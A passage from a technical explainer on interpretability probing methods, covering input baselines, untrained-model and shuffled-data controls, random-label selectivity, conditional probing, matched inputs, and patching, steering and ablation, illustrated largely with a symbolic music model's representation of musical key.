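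The deceptive requests are better evidence that the activations hold more than word counts. The probe got 174 of the 220 targeted labels right, compared with 137 for the better baselines. Probes on three other models had similar leads when all three labels had to be right. But the advantage was uneven. For changes in the world, the probe was right on 71 of 73 requests and the best baseline on 58. For outside information, the probe was right on 56 of 77 and the best baseline on 50.

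The deceptive set was also designed to be hard for methods that use word counts, so it is fairer to compare how far each method fell from its score on ordinary requests. When all three labels had to be correct, the probe lost 34 points and the bag of words lost 45, so the probe seems to depend on surface cues too, though less heavily. The set may also favour language models, because GPT-5 wrote the requests and another language model labelled them independently as part of the screening. Requests that language models tend to misread would have been less likely to pass.

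The baselines also affect the paper's main claim, that models hold this information but do not express it. When Choo and colleagues gave Llama four examples and asked it to classify the ordinary requests in words, it got all three labels right 68% of the time, compared with 94% for the probe. The bag of words scored 83%, also well above Llama's own answers. A classifier trained on 1,600 labelled requests can learn how the annotators applied their rules, so part of the gap between the probe and Llama's answers may come from the training data rather than hidden knowledge.

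### Essay length and language level

A baseline can also show whether a probe's advantage holds on new data. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) predicted foreign-language learners' proficiency from 6,049 of their essays. The essays came from nine collections in seven languages and were labelled on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2, with the top two levels merged. They trained five types of probe on activations from seven embedding models. The baseline used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

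They measured agreement with the labels by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It penalises large errors more than small ones. In one test, the training and test essays came from the same nine collections. In the other, they trained on eight collections and tested on the ninth, leaving out each collection in turn.

| Test essays | Three length measures | Average of all probes |
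|---|---|---|
| From the same collections | 0.446 | 0.587 |
| From a new collection | 0.336 | 0.379 |

The probes' lead shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Averaged over layers and probe types, two of the seven models did worse than the length baseline on new collections. The best combination of model, layer and probe reached 0.520, so some layers may hold a signal that transfers. However, this was the highest of many results, and the best layer and probe type varied irregularly.

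They conclude that the probes learned features of particular collections, such as topic and language, more than a general measure of proficiency. The label counts partly support this. In the Italian collection, 775 of 806 essays are at just two levels, so recognising Italian narrows the likely levels to two. Based on the published counts, always choosing the most common level in an essay's collection would score about 0.20. A baseline that combined collection and length might therefore have come closer to the probes in the first test. The published baseline also used a different classifier, an ensemble of decision trees, which may account for some of the gap.

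Inconsistent labels could also cause poor transfer. In one Portuguese collection, the label is the level of the student's course. In one of the English collections, 37 judges compared essays in pairs, and its creators converted the rankings into levels. Even a perfect measure of proficiency would not agree fully with both. However, the baseline used the same labels, and its score fell by only 25%, compared with 35% for the probes.

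The pooling method does not explain which models transferred well. The models without a causal mask used mean pooling, and the others used a token at the end of the essay. The mean-pooled models had both the highest and the lowest average scores on new collections, at 0.420 and 0.311.

### The circle of fifths from chord counts

Claims about how keys or chords are arranged in a model's activations also need baselines. The circle of fifths has already appeared in vectors learned from data on which chords occur together. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) explains why such data produce a circle.

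The argument is easiest to follow for the twelve major chords alone. Number them from 0 to 11 in semitones above C, and let s(d) measure how strongly two chords d semitones apart tend to occur near each other. If this depends only on d, each row of the table of co-occurrences is the previous row shifted by one place. The main patterns in such a table are always waves. Wave k places chord m on a circle at an angle of 30° × k × m, and its strength is

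strength(k) = sum over d from 0 to 11 of s(d) × cos(30° × k × d)

Suppose that chords a fifth apart (seven semitones in one direction or five in the other) occur together far more often than any others. The strongest wave is then k = 5, because among k from 1 to 6, cos(30° × k × 7) is highest at k = 5, where it is 0.87. In this wave, moving up seven semitones turns a chord by 1,050°, which is 30° short of three full turns, so neighbours on the circle are a fifth apart. Word vectors trained on co-occurrence approximately follow the strongest waves, so the circle of fifths appears in them without any rule of harmony.

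Real chord counts are close to this ideal. Storan and colleagues counted how often the 24 major and minor chords occurred within three chords of each other in 371 Bach chorales. They assumed that the counts stay the same under transposition and under inversion, which turns intervals upside down and swaps major with minor chords. This assumption reduced the table from 300 independent numbers to 19 and still explained 82% of the variation. The chord vectors it predicted had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the vectors from the actual counts, where 1 means the same direction.

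The same circle appeared in the activations of ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a similarity of 0.91. This is weaker evidence that chord counts shaped the model, because the prediction came from similarities among ChordBERT's own activations rather than from the Bach counts, and the researchers chose a layer where the pattern was strong. The result shows that ChordBERT's activations have nearly the same symmetry as the chord counts, but it does not show how they acquired it.

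Learned chord vectors mainly reflect which chords occur in the same passage, and chord order contributes little to the circle of fifths they form. *Emergent Tonal Structure in Learned Chord Embeddings* trained chord vectors on movements from Beethoven's piano sonatas and measured how well they separated chords in a key from chords outside it. With transposed copies in the training data, the AUROC was 0.93 for major keys and 0.89 for minor keys. Shuffling the chords within each sequence preserved the circle and left the AUROC at about 0.92, whereas mixing chords across sequences lowered it to nearly 0.5.

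Transposed copies make the training data symmetrical by design. Even without them, 98% of the major chords a fifth away from a given major chord were among its two nearest major chords, compared with 18% for random placement.

We would therefore expect to find a circle of fifths in Aria's activations even if Aria had learned only which notes and chords tend to occur together. It would be more informative to find a structure that chord counts cannot produce, such as a consistent difference between G major chords that lead to C and those that follow C.

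## Controls: untrained models, shuffled data, random labels and matched inputs

An input baseline replaces the activations with simple statistics of the input, while a control keeps the probe and changes something else, such as the model's weights, the order of the notes, the labels or the choice of pieces. Each change rules out some explanations for a high score but not others.

### Untrained models and removed attention

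The untrained-model control replaces the trained weights with random ones but keeps the architecture, tokens, pooling method and labelled pieces, so it removes only what the model learned in training. If the linear probe scores higher on the trained model, training made the label easier to decode.

In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) ran this control on whole-sequence labels. They had GPT-4o-mini write two million short English stories from prompts that set a theme, topic, style and narrative feature. They trained small language models on the stories and probed the models for those four labels. Their probe weights each activation h_t by its dot product with a learned vector p and divides the sum by the number of tokens. This pooling worked far better than plain averaging or softmax attention pooling, the latter of which often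 concentrated on a single token.

The team reported accuracies relative to the best score for each label. In the 35-million-parameter model, the probes kept 50% to 80% of their relative accuracy when the team ablated attention, and about 40% when it re-initialised all the weights.

Removing attention keeps the embeddings and MLPs but stops information from moving between tokens. If the model also has no position vectors, the activation for token v is then some fixed vector g(v) at every position, however many layers follow. With f_v as the share of token v, the pooled vector is

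z = sum over tokens v of f_v × (p · g(v)) × g(v)

This is linear in the token shares, so the probe is again a classifier on token counts. Those counts can predict the label well here, because a story about pirates will probably mention ships and treasure. Finke and colleagues also describe their controls as partly re-initialised models, so some random attention may have remained. Random attention mixes tokens without learned selection, so token counts are still the most likely source of the score.

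The lost accuracy, between a fifth and a half, probably overstates what learned attention contributes, because the MLPs were trained with attention's output and receive unfamiliar inputs without it.

The result for random weights is striking because guessing among the 48 topic labels would be right only about 2% of the time. The random model did worse than the one without attention, possibly because of its embeddings. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and the activations have 512 numbers, so the pooled vector cannot keep every token's count separate. Trained embeddings tend to place related words close together, which helps a probe combine their counts. A trained model can therefore beat an untrained one through its embedding table alone. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the blocks would show what the blocks add.

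Silberschein and colleagues report no untrained-model control for Aria. Such a control would be most useful for interpreting the late rise in key accuracy, from layer 10. As shown earlier, attention with small random weights is close to uniform, so an untrained Aria might carry a rough count of notes to the last token of each bar within a layer or two. If the untrained copy's key accuracy stayed flat after that, the late rise would have to come from training.

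A tie between the two models would be harder to interpret. It would show that a probe can reach the same score on an untrained model, but the trained model may still represent the label. Random MLPs compute non-linear functions of their input that a linear probe can use, so an untrained model may even beat a linear classifier on note counts. The untrained model's score can also vary with its random weights, so the experimenter should average over several random initializations.

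### Shuffling the notes

An experimenter can shuffle a piece in Aria's format by permuting its pitch tokens and leaving the onset and duration tokens in place. This preserves the pitch-class histogram, rhythm and length, but it destroys the melody and chords and usually changes the last note. An averaged probe at layer 0 must give the same score after the shuffle, apart from rounding, so this is a good test of the code. If a probe at a higher layer also keeps its accuracy, note counts are enough to explain its score.

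Shuffling pitch tokens across all the pieces in a collection also destroys each piece's pitch histogram. Every piece then has roughly the same mix of notes, and key accuracy should fall to the majority-class rate. If it stays higher, the probe is using something that the shuffle preserved, such as length or rhythm. More limited shuffles can narrow down which kind of order matters. Rearranging whole bars disrupts the large-scale structure of the piece but keeps the chords. If pitches are shuffled only within each bar, the chords are lost but most changes of key remain.

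It also matters which data the experimenter shuffles:

| Shuffled data | Held fixed | What a lower score can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Test pieces only | Model and trained probe | The probe relied on order, or the odd input produced activations unlike those it was trained on |
| The probe's training and test pieces | Model | Key is harder to read from this model when the notes have no order |
| The model's training corpus | Architecture, amount of data and test pieces | Order in the training data helped the model make key readable |

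Retraining the probe solves one problem in the top row by letting the probe adapt to the activations that shuffled music produces. The model still receives music unlike anything in its training data. A score that stays high after shuffling is also limited evidence about normal music, because a probe may use order and counts together there and rely on counts alone when order is gone.

A study posted to an online forum in June 2026 compared models trained on real and shuffled data in seven domains, including Bach's music, routes through city streets and web-server logs. For each domain, the author trained the same architecture on real sequences, on sequences with the tokens shuffled within each one, and on sequences with the tokens shuffled across the whole corpus. The results are tentative because the study has a single author, who relied heavily on an AI assistant for the code, and the models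 have only 0.27 to 13 million parameters.

In music, the author checked how often the next pitch was within seven semitones of the previous one. The rate was 96% for the model trained on real music, 64% for the one trained on notes shuffled within pieces, and 56% for the one trained on notes shuffled across pieces. Of the 40-point gap between the best and worst models, 8 points therefore come from keeping each piece's notes together and 32 from the order of the notes.

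The author also compared probes on trained and untrained models, using small non-linear probes and five random seeds. For the identity of the current chord, probes on the trained model scored 0.089 higher. For the beat of the bar, the difference was only 0.006. These results fit the author's hypothesis that a model encodes the information needed to predict the next token, since the chord helps to predict the next pitch and the beat does not. However, the author did not publish a prediction about music before running these tests. Training improved the chord score, but the comparison does not show whether the improvement came from the embeddings or from context. That distinction mattered in the city models, where the author found that most of the location signal was already in the embedding table.

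### Random labels and the probe's capacity

A powerful probe might learn the answers itself, whatever the activations contain. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the activations and changed the labels. They studied part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. They define selectivity as

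selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the large MLP can memorise nearly everything, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence that the activations are organised by part of speech. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there.

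Critics have questioned what the random-label control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best model for that task memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its own method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Activations that preserve word identity make random tags easier to learn, so the control score partly depends on the model being probed. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, so any complexity the probe needs for memorising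 adds to the total.

Low selectivity can also come from the label itself. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for a word's lexeme (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and for its inflection, such as past tense. Linear probes identified English lexemes with 80% to 100% accuracy in early layers, yet selectivity stayed near zero, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection. A word's form nearly determines its lexeme, so learning lexemes is much like learning an arbitrary label for each form. The low selectivity therefore does not show that the models lose information about which word they are processing.

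The random-label control suits musical key badly because whole pieces, unlike words, do not recur. If an experimenter gives each chorale a random key, nothing in a new chorale reveals its label, so any probe will score at about chance on held-out pieces. Selectivity then adds almost nothing to the usual comparison with chance. A classifier on the pitch-class histogram, with no neural network, would pass just as easily. If it identified 60% of real keys and 6% of random ones, its selectivity would be 54 points. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but even if the activations do encode it, the information may have been just as easy to read from the input.

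Random labels can still expose leaks between the training and test sets. Suppose each chorale is given a random key, which all its bars share. If a probe predicts these keys better than chance on the test bars, the split has probably put bars from the same chorale in both sets, allowing the probe to identify the chorale. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a similar control for labels that change within a sequence, moving each sequence's full list of labels to another sequence. On a task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, mean control accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while probes trained on the real labels scored at least 0.9997.

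### When position predicts the label

A probe may also succeed by detecting an activation's position in the sequence. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted random labels to test for this. They had language models reason in writing about questions from 25 tasks, then copied each token's activation into a run without written reasoning. They labelled the activation by whether that run gave the correct answer. Activations from earlier tokens led to correct answers more often, so a probe could predict the label from position alone.

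One of their controls gives all activations at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by working out the position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link to particular questions. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, probes trained on the real labels had a mean AUROC of 0.836, against 0.615 for random labels by position and 0.552 for labels shuffled within positions. Probes can read position to some extent, but it explains little of the score.

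Neither control holds the token fixed. If activations at words that state the answer, such as "True", are labelled successful more often wherever those words occur, a probe could score well by recognising the words. Shuffling labels only among activations at the same token would test whether it does.

The forum study had a similar problem with web-server logs. Its label was the number of large responses so far in a session, which can only grow as the session continues. The author had publicly predicted that a probe on the trained model would score at most 0.10 higher than one on an untrained model, but the gap was 0.291. The author added two position controls only after this prediction had failed. One compared only activations at the same position, and the other used regression to remove whatever position could predict. Under the stricter control, the gap was 0.220, about three quarters of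 the original.

For Aria, the bar number could help predict the key. If the chorales in G minor were the longest, late bars would come from G minor unusually often. Shuffling the keys among bars with the same number would show how much a probe can gain from the bar number.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from a probe's can hide what the activations contribute, because the two may succeed on different pieces. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose giving both inputs to one classifier. They train it once on the baseline joined to the activations, and once on the baseline joined to zeros. With cross-entropy as the loss, the contribution of the activations is

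gain = loss(baseline alone) − loss(baseline and activations together)

The test pieces, labels and type of classifier stay fixed. The method doesn't count anything the classifier could already get from the baseline, so a clear gain on held-out pieces shows that the activations add usable information about the label.

The following figures are invented. Suppose a classifier on the pitch-class histogram finds the key of 78% of pieces and a probe on the activations finds 80%. The table shows two ways in which the experiment could continue, with the loss in bits:

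| Input | Accuracy, similar errors | Loss, similar errors | Accuracy, different errors | Loss, different errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 78% | 1.00 | 78% | 1.00 |
| Activations | 80% | 0.95 | 80% | 0.95 |
| Both | 81% | 0.92 | 91% | 0.45 |
| Gain over the histogram | 3 points | 0.08 | 13 points | 0.55 |

A probe with 80% accuracy beats a histogram baseline with 78% by two points, whether or not they make similar errors. If their errors are similar, the probe adds almost nothing to the histogram, and it would be misleading to credit the model with the probe's accuracy. If their errors are different, the activations contain a good deal of information that the histogram lacks.

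Hewitt and colleagues used a model's own non-contextual word embeddings as the baseline, a method called conditional probing. They applied it to RoBERTa, a text model without a causal mask, and found that the part-of-speech information the model added from context persisted into deeper layers. Only the information already available in the embeddings faded, which made part-of-speech information overall seem to fade in the later layers.

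They also tested the sentiment of whole sentences, averaging the activations over words. The baseline was an average of embeddings, much like the layer-0 tally described earlier. In ELMo, the first contextual layer added 0.17 bits to this baseline and the second added 0.13. A two-class label carries at most one bit, so both layers add a modest but real amount of information beyond what a linear classifier can get from the averaged embeddings. The same experiment on Aria would join the layer-0 average to the average from each later layer.

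The gain depends on the type of classifier. As with a separate baseline, a linear classifier can gain even if the model computed only a non-linear function of the note counts. To rule this out, the experimenter can train a small neural network on the histogram and add its predictions to the baseline. The joined classifier also has many more weights, so it needs a suitable penalty and a test on held-out pieces. Otherwise, overfitting can hide a real contribution.

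### Matched inputs for key

Instead of adjusting for a confound afterwards, an experimenter can choose or edit pieces so that the confound no longer predicts the label:

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in relative keys with nearly equal histograms | Note counts | Chords, order, bass notes, octaves and the final note |
| Every piece transposed to all twelve tonics | Unequal use of tonics and links between mode and particular notes | Note counts as evidence of key, and unequal numbers of major and minor pieces |
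| Whole pieces held out | Recognition of a piece from its other bars | Habits shared across a composer or collection |
| Equal length and the same final note | Length and the tendency to end on the tonic | Note counts, chords and earlier cadences |

A matched pair might consist of an extract in C major and one in A minor that use each pitch class about equally often. Such pairs can be hard to find because music in A minor often raises G to G sharp. The experimenter should train the histogram baseline on the same pairs and check that it scores about 50%. If the probe does clearly better, it must be using something other than the pitch-class counts. This could be a simple cue, such as a final A or a low A in the bass. The higher score therefore does not show that the model has analysed the harmony.

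Adding the last design removes one of those cues. For example, both extracts could be 64 notes long and stop on an E, which belongs to both scales. Cutting a piece short also removes its final cadence, often the clearest evidence of its key, so scores may also fall because the key is harder to identify.

All twelve transpositions of a chorale must be in the same split. If the C major version is in the training set and the D major version is in the test set, a probe may identify the chorale from its rhythm. Bach harmonised some hymn tunes several times, and those settings should also stay together. Large shifts can push notes outside the usual vocal range, so shifts of at most six semitones up or down are safer.

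Silberschein and colleagues matched inputs even more closely for their interventions, using pairs of chorale openings that differ in one note. They lowered the third of the chord before a cadence by one semitone, which in C major turns a B into a B flat. In a 100-note opening, this changes two histogram entries by only 0.01 each. But the edit leaves the home-key label unchanged and always makes the same type of change, so a probe trained to separate the two versions might only detect the altered note.

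### Length, shared words and probability in a study of grammar

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, combined several of these precautions when probing for another whole-sequence label, whether a sentence is grammatical. They tested 25 language models, mostly on pairs of sentences that differ minimally, such as "like" and "likes" after "These dogs". Their probe read the final layer at the closing punctuation mark and used the difference between the two classes' average activations. Before fitting it, they subtracted the average activation for each token, so the probe could not succeed by telling full stops from question marks.

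A probe counted as successful only if it did significantly better than copies trained on shuffled labels and led them by at least five percentage points. A further control probed the word just before the error, where both versions of a sentence could still continue grammatically. The probes found no signal there but did find one at the error itself. This links the signal to the error and rules out general differences between the sentences before that point as its source.

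To check for length and shared words, they fitted a probe on each of 40 datasets and tested it on all 40. Probes did better when the training and test datasets had similar sentence lengths, vocabulary or activations. After they removed these effects with a regression, accuracy was still well above that with shuffled labels, so these similarities alone do not explain the transfer. The regression compares datasets and does not test whether length predicts grammaticality within a dataset, but the sentence pairs largely prevent length from doing so.

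Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable than ungrammatical ones, so Li and Kim fitted probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, and tested them on other sentences. A probe that had learned to detect probability should have failed, but the largest drop in any model's average accuracy was 3.19 points. However, some probes responded to related properties such as plausibility, and Li and Kim conclude that the direction they found mixes grammaticality with general acceptability.

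This design would also work well for musical key. The training set would contain C major pieces whose note counts are more typical of A minor, and A minor pieces whose note counts are more typical of C major. If the probe still identified the key of ordinary pieces, note counts could not explain its success.

### Are note counts a confound or part of key?

Removing the note histogram may remove real evidence, because a key is partly defined by its notes. A model that worked out the key from note counts, as the Krumhansl–Schmuckler algorithm does, would have computed something musical, but it could still show almost no conditional gain over a good baseline and fail on matched pairs. These controls test whether the activations contain evidence of key beyond note counts, so failing them does not show that the model has no representation of key.

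The objection is stronger for some pairs of keys than for others. Matching the note histograms of pieces in C major and G major would remove what distinguishes the two scales. Relative keys differ in their tonic, and note counts give only indirect evidence of the tonic, so telling these keys apart is still a fair musical test after the counts are matched. This is why the paired design above uses relative keys.

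Matched pairs are also unusually hard because they exclude the pieces whose notes make the key obvious. If the extracts are ambiguous, a probe accuracy of 65% may be close to the best possible. Musicians could label the same extracts to provide a realistic ceiling. If they agreed with the official key only 70% of the time, 65% would be a strong result, but if they agreed 95% of the time, the model would be missing most of what a listener can hear.

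## Tests of whether the model uses what the probe finds

Patching, steering and ablation can show whether the key that a probe reads from Aria's activations affects the notes Aria generates.

### Patching, steering and ablation

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. The experimenter runs the model on an input x′, stores an activation, and puts it in place of the corresponding one during a run on x:

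h_t(x) ← h_t(x′)

The later layers then run as usual. If the output moves towards what the model would produce for x′, the later layers act on some difference between the two inputs. Patching uses only activations that the model itself produces, but it copies every difference that has reached that position, not just the difference in label.

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction v:

h_t ← h_t + α v

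Steering often uses a direction from a probe, so it tests the probe's finding more directly. But it may create an activation that no input would produce.

Ablation removes something. For a direction v of length one, the experimenter subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

h_t ← h_t − (v · h_t) v

Removing the direction v from a model's activations makes a linear probe with weights v give every input the same score. If the model's behaviour changes, it depended on something along that direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removes a direction at three points in every layer, so that no layer can write it back. As a control, it also removes a direction that had failed an earlier check. If that changed behaviour too, the intervention would be disturbing the model generally.

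Experimenters can also ablate a whole component by setting its output to zero or to its average over a dataset. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats these two methods as different doses of the same intervention, so the choice between them can affect the result.

### One altered note

In C major, the dominant chord is G, B and D, and it usually leads to the tonic chord, C, E and G. Musicians write these chords as V and I, and use lower case for minor chords. The submediant, vi, is the A minor chord, and i is the C minor chord.

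To make the one-note edit described earlier, Silberschein and colleagues cut chorales off at the end of the dominant chord and lowered its middle note, from B to B flat in C major. Aria then continued both versions of the 184 major and 91 minor openings three times. In major chorales, the edit reduced the share of continuations that resolved to the tonic from 87.5% to 51.4%, and more went to vi and other chords. In minor chorales, about 60% of the originals resolved to i, and the edit clearly reduced that share too.

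To locate the effect, they patched the last token of the prompt from the edited version into the original, one layer at a time. They scored each continuation by its first note. For example, if the original resolves to C major and the edited version to A minor, an A counts as a success and a G as a failure. C and E do not count because they belong to both chords. Pairs in which both versions resolve to the same chord do not count either, so the score uses only some of the 275 pairs.

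Patching had little effect in layers 0 to 5. The effect grew from about layer 6 through the later layers. The team concludes that Aria's harmonic computation develops progressively from the middle layers onward.

The experiment's design explains part of this curve. The prompt ends in a duration token that is normally the same in both versions, so patching at that position can only have an effect after attention has brought information about the altered note there.

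Patching the final layer replaces everything from which Aria computes the next token, so the effect must be at its maximum there. Only the layer at which the curve rises is informative, and a rise at layer 6 may show when the information arrives rather than when Aria computes the harmony. Patching the altered pitch token as well would help to distinguish these two possibilities. The effect of that patch should start high and fall as the information spreads to other positions.

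The contrast is also a local change of chord within one chorale, and both versions have the same home key. The patch shows that Aria uses the difference between a G major and a G minor chord, but it does not test whether Aria uses the key that the probe predicts.

The patching effect appears in roughly the layers where mode becomes readable. However, as suggested earlier, the mode probe may partly read the type of the latest chord, which the edit changes. An experimenter could check this by running the probe on the original and edited versions. If the B flat alone often changes the probe's output from major to minor, the patching effect and the probe's accuracy may both reflect the latest chord.

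A patching test for key would use two openings, one in C major and one in A minor, followed by the same final bars, which contain only notes that both keys share. Patching the last token's activations from one sequence into the other would then copy only what Aria had carried over from the earlier bars. If the openings also had the same note counts, those counts could not explain a shift from C major to A minor chords.

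### Steering the cadence

The steering experiments took their directions from the probes. At each layer, the team subtracted the probe's weights for one class from those for another and scaled the result to the typical length of an activation. A strength of α = 0.1 adds a vector one tenth that long. They steered major chorales, 81% of which resolved to the tonic without steering, and for each direction reported the strength with the largest harmonic effect.

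| Direction | Layers | α | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the parallel minor | 11–15 | 0.10 | 57% resolve to i |
| Towards the relative minor | 11–15 | 0.15 | 32% resolve to vi |
| From major to minor mode | 5–10 | 0.25 | Resolutions to I fall from 110 to 58, with no single replacement |

Steering at layer 12 alone moved 76 of 118 test cases towards the parallel minor. Comparable shifts towards the relative minor required steering across the full range of layers.

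Key steering left the music mostly intact. At most 2.9% of the outputs had malformed notes. A measure of distance from Bach's chorales rose from 80 without steering to 85 for the relative minor and 107 for the parallel minor. Bach's fugues score 196 on the same measure.

The paper gives no such figures for mode steering, where they would matter most. Because each layer adds to the running total, pushes at several layers accumulate. If the six mode directions were similar, the pushes would add up to about 1.5 times the length of a typical activation, compared with 0.5 for the parallel minor. A push that large could disturb Aria's choice of chord for reasons unrelated to mode, and a general disturbance would produce scattered resolutions.

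A push of the same size in a random direction would show how much effect any push has, but the paper reports no such control. Random pushes can have a considerable effect. Sadeghi and Becker steered language models towards "unknown", which made them decline to answer more of the questions on which they had been wrong and unsure. The increases in three models were 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for random directions with the same side effect on neutral text.

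Automatic scoring can also hide damage to the model's outputs. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which steers a language model between conflicting formatting instructions, one setting had a raw score of 0.276 even though 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops.

### A key or a set of favoured notes?

The main doubt about key steering is that a direction which merely favours certain notes would also change the chords. Suppose the direction from C major to C minor makes E flat, A flat and B flat more likely and E, A and B less likely. Aria would then often write C, E flat and G after the dominant, and a chord labeller would count this as a resolution to i, even if no later layer represented C minor as a key.

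Individual features of notes can be steered. In *Closing the Loop*, Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026) steered pitch and duration in another symbolic music model.

If the directions work by favouring certain notes, that would also explain why the parallel minor needed a weaker push than the relative minor, a difference Silberschein and colleagues attribute to Aria placing relative keys closer together. A direction from C major to C minor can favour three notes that C major lacks, while one from C major to A minor has far fewer such notes to favour.

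The relative-minor result is ambiguous in another way. An A minor chord after G major does not mean that the music has left C major, because moving from V to vi is a standard surprise ending in a major key, called a deceptive cadence. If the music had moved to A minor, the continuation should soon use that key's dominant, E major, which contains G sharp.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by comparing steering with a fixed bonus for certain notes, added directly to the scores from which Aria computes the probability of each pitch token. The activations would stay unchanged, and the experimenter would choose the bonus so that the generated music has the same pitch-class histogram as the steered music. If the bonus produced as many resolutions to i as steering did, the chord counts would not be evidence of an abstract key.

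The sharper comparison uses the same note in different contexts. Music in C minor often has B flat, but usually B in a dominant chord that leads to the tonic. If s is the bonus for B flat relative to B, then

log(P(B flat) / P(B)) rises by s in every context

because a fixed bonus ignores what came before. A direction that moved Aria into C minor should instead favour B flat in the middle of a phrase while leaving B likely just before a cadence. Finding that pattern would show that later layers combine the direction with the harmonic context. It would still not show that Aria normally relies on the direction, since steering could create the effect artificially.

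Mode steering is in some ways a cleaner test than key steering because, as shown earlier, the same note can be evidence for major or minor, depending on the tonic. If steering along the mode direction had reliably turned I into i in all keys, a preference for certain notes could not have explained it. Instead, steering reduced the number of tonic chords without replacing them with any specific chord. This gives no comparable evidence that the model uses mode, even though a probe predicts mode with 82.1% accuracy.

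### Cutting links between tokens

In *Harmonic Circuit*, Yu and Xia (2026) used ablation to find which connections a model needs to predict a tonic chord. They studied ChatMusician, a 7-billion-parameter language model adapted to music, and MuPT, a 190-million-parameter music model. Both read music as text in ABC notation, where a line such as K:A gives the key and chord names appear in quotation marks before the notes.

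The task uses passages that begin on a tonic chord and end with a dominant followed by a tonic. One example is in A major, with the chords A, B minor, E and A. The model receives everything up to the opening quotation mark of the last chord name and should predict the letter A. The main test has 963 such passages from folk tunes, 882 in major keys and 81 in minor.

Yu and Xia treat attention from token j to token i in a given layer as a link. To measure its strength, they remove the vector that attention carries from j to i and record how much the L1 norm of token i's activation shrinks. They then divide this decrease by the sum of the decreases for all of token i's sources. They build the circuit from the position that makes the prediction. At each step they add the strongest available link, and the links into its source token in lower layers become available. They stop once the circuit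 includes every token.

The test sets the attention weights on all the circuit's links to zero. The control does the same to an equal number of randomly chosen links.

| | ChatMusician | MuPT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all links between tokens | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| Share of total contribution, including each token's to itself | about 25% | about 30% |
| Correct predictions that became wrong | 83.2% | 88.3% |
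| Passages where cutting the circuit hurt more than cutting random links | 95.6% | 75.4% |

Cutting random links barely changed the predictions. The circuit's effect remained when the researchers compared only the twelve possible chord roots, so the models did not just switch to another kind of symbol.

The random control is weak, however, because the search selects strong links. The circuit therefore carries a quarter or more of the total contribution, while an equal number of random links would carry far less. A fairer control would remove links of the same total strength from outside the circuit. Yu and Xia also leave the remaining attention weights unchanged, so cutting many strong links greatly reduces the attention output, which could damage the model's performance in general.

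In a more specific test, they compared types of link by removing equal numbers from each part of the circuit, under 50 on average. They measured how much this shrank the correct letter's lead over the best wrong letter, compared with removing random links. Removing links within a single chord name reduced the lead by 1.36 in ChatMusician and 0.44 in MuPT. Removing links outside chord names had almost no effect, although these make up 58% of ChatMusician's circuit and 68% of MuPT's.

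These results are little evidence of whether a model can work out the key from notes, because the input states the key and names the chords. On 98 four-part chorales, cutting MuPT's links from bass notes did less damage than cutting random links, although musicians normally look to the bass for a chord's root. The bass mattered less to the model because the chord names already gave the roots. Repeating the experiment without the key line and chord names would be a better test. Aria's input contains neither, and its tokenizer discards key information, as Bradshaw, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Symbolic Piano Performance*.

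Ablation also does not explain what the necessary parts do. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) notes that a search for attention heads whose removal damages a behaviour finds causal targets but does not show what role they play. For example, the links in chord names might carry information about the key, the previous chord or just the spelling of a symbol.

### Why the best probe can steer badly

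A direction can read a label well by cancelling noise that has nothing to do with the label. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is the label, +1 or −1, plus some noise n, and the second is n/5. The average activations of the two classes differ only in the first entry, so the mean difference points along (1, 0). A perfect probe subtracts five times the second entry from the first:

(label + n) − 5 × (n/5) = label

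The probe's direction is (1, −5), which has length 5.1. If the later layers use only the first entry, a push of length one along the mean difference changes that entry by 1. The same push along the probe direction changes it by 1/5.1, or about 0.2, because most of the push goes into the second entry, which the probe uses to cancel noise. If the later layers cancelled the noise as the probe does, the probe direction would steer better. How well a direction steers therefore depends on how the rest of the model uses the activation.

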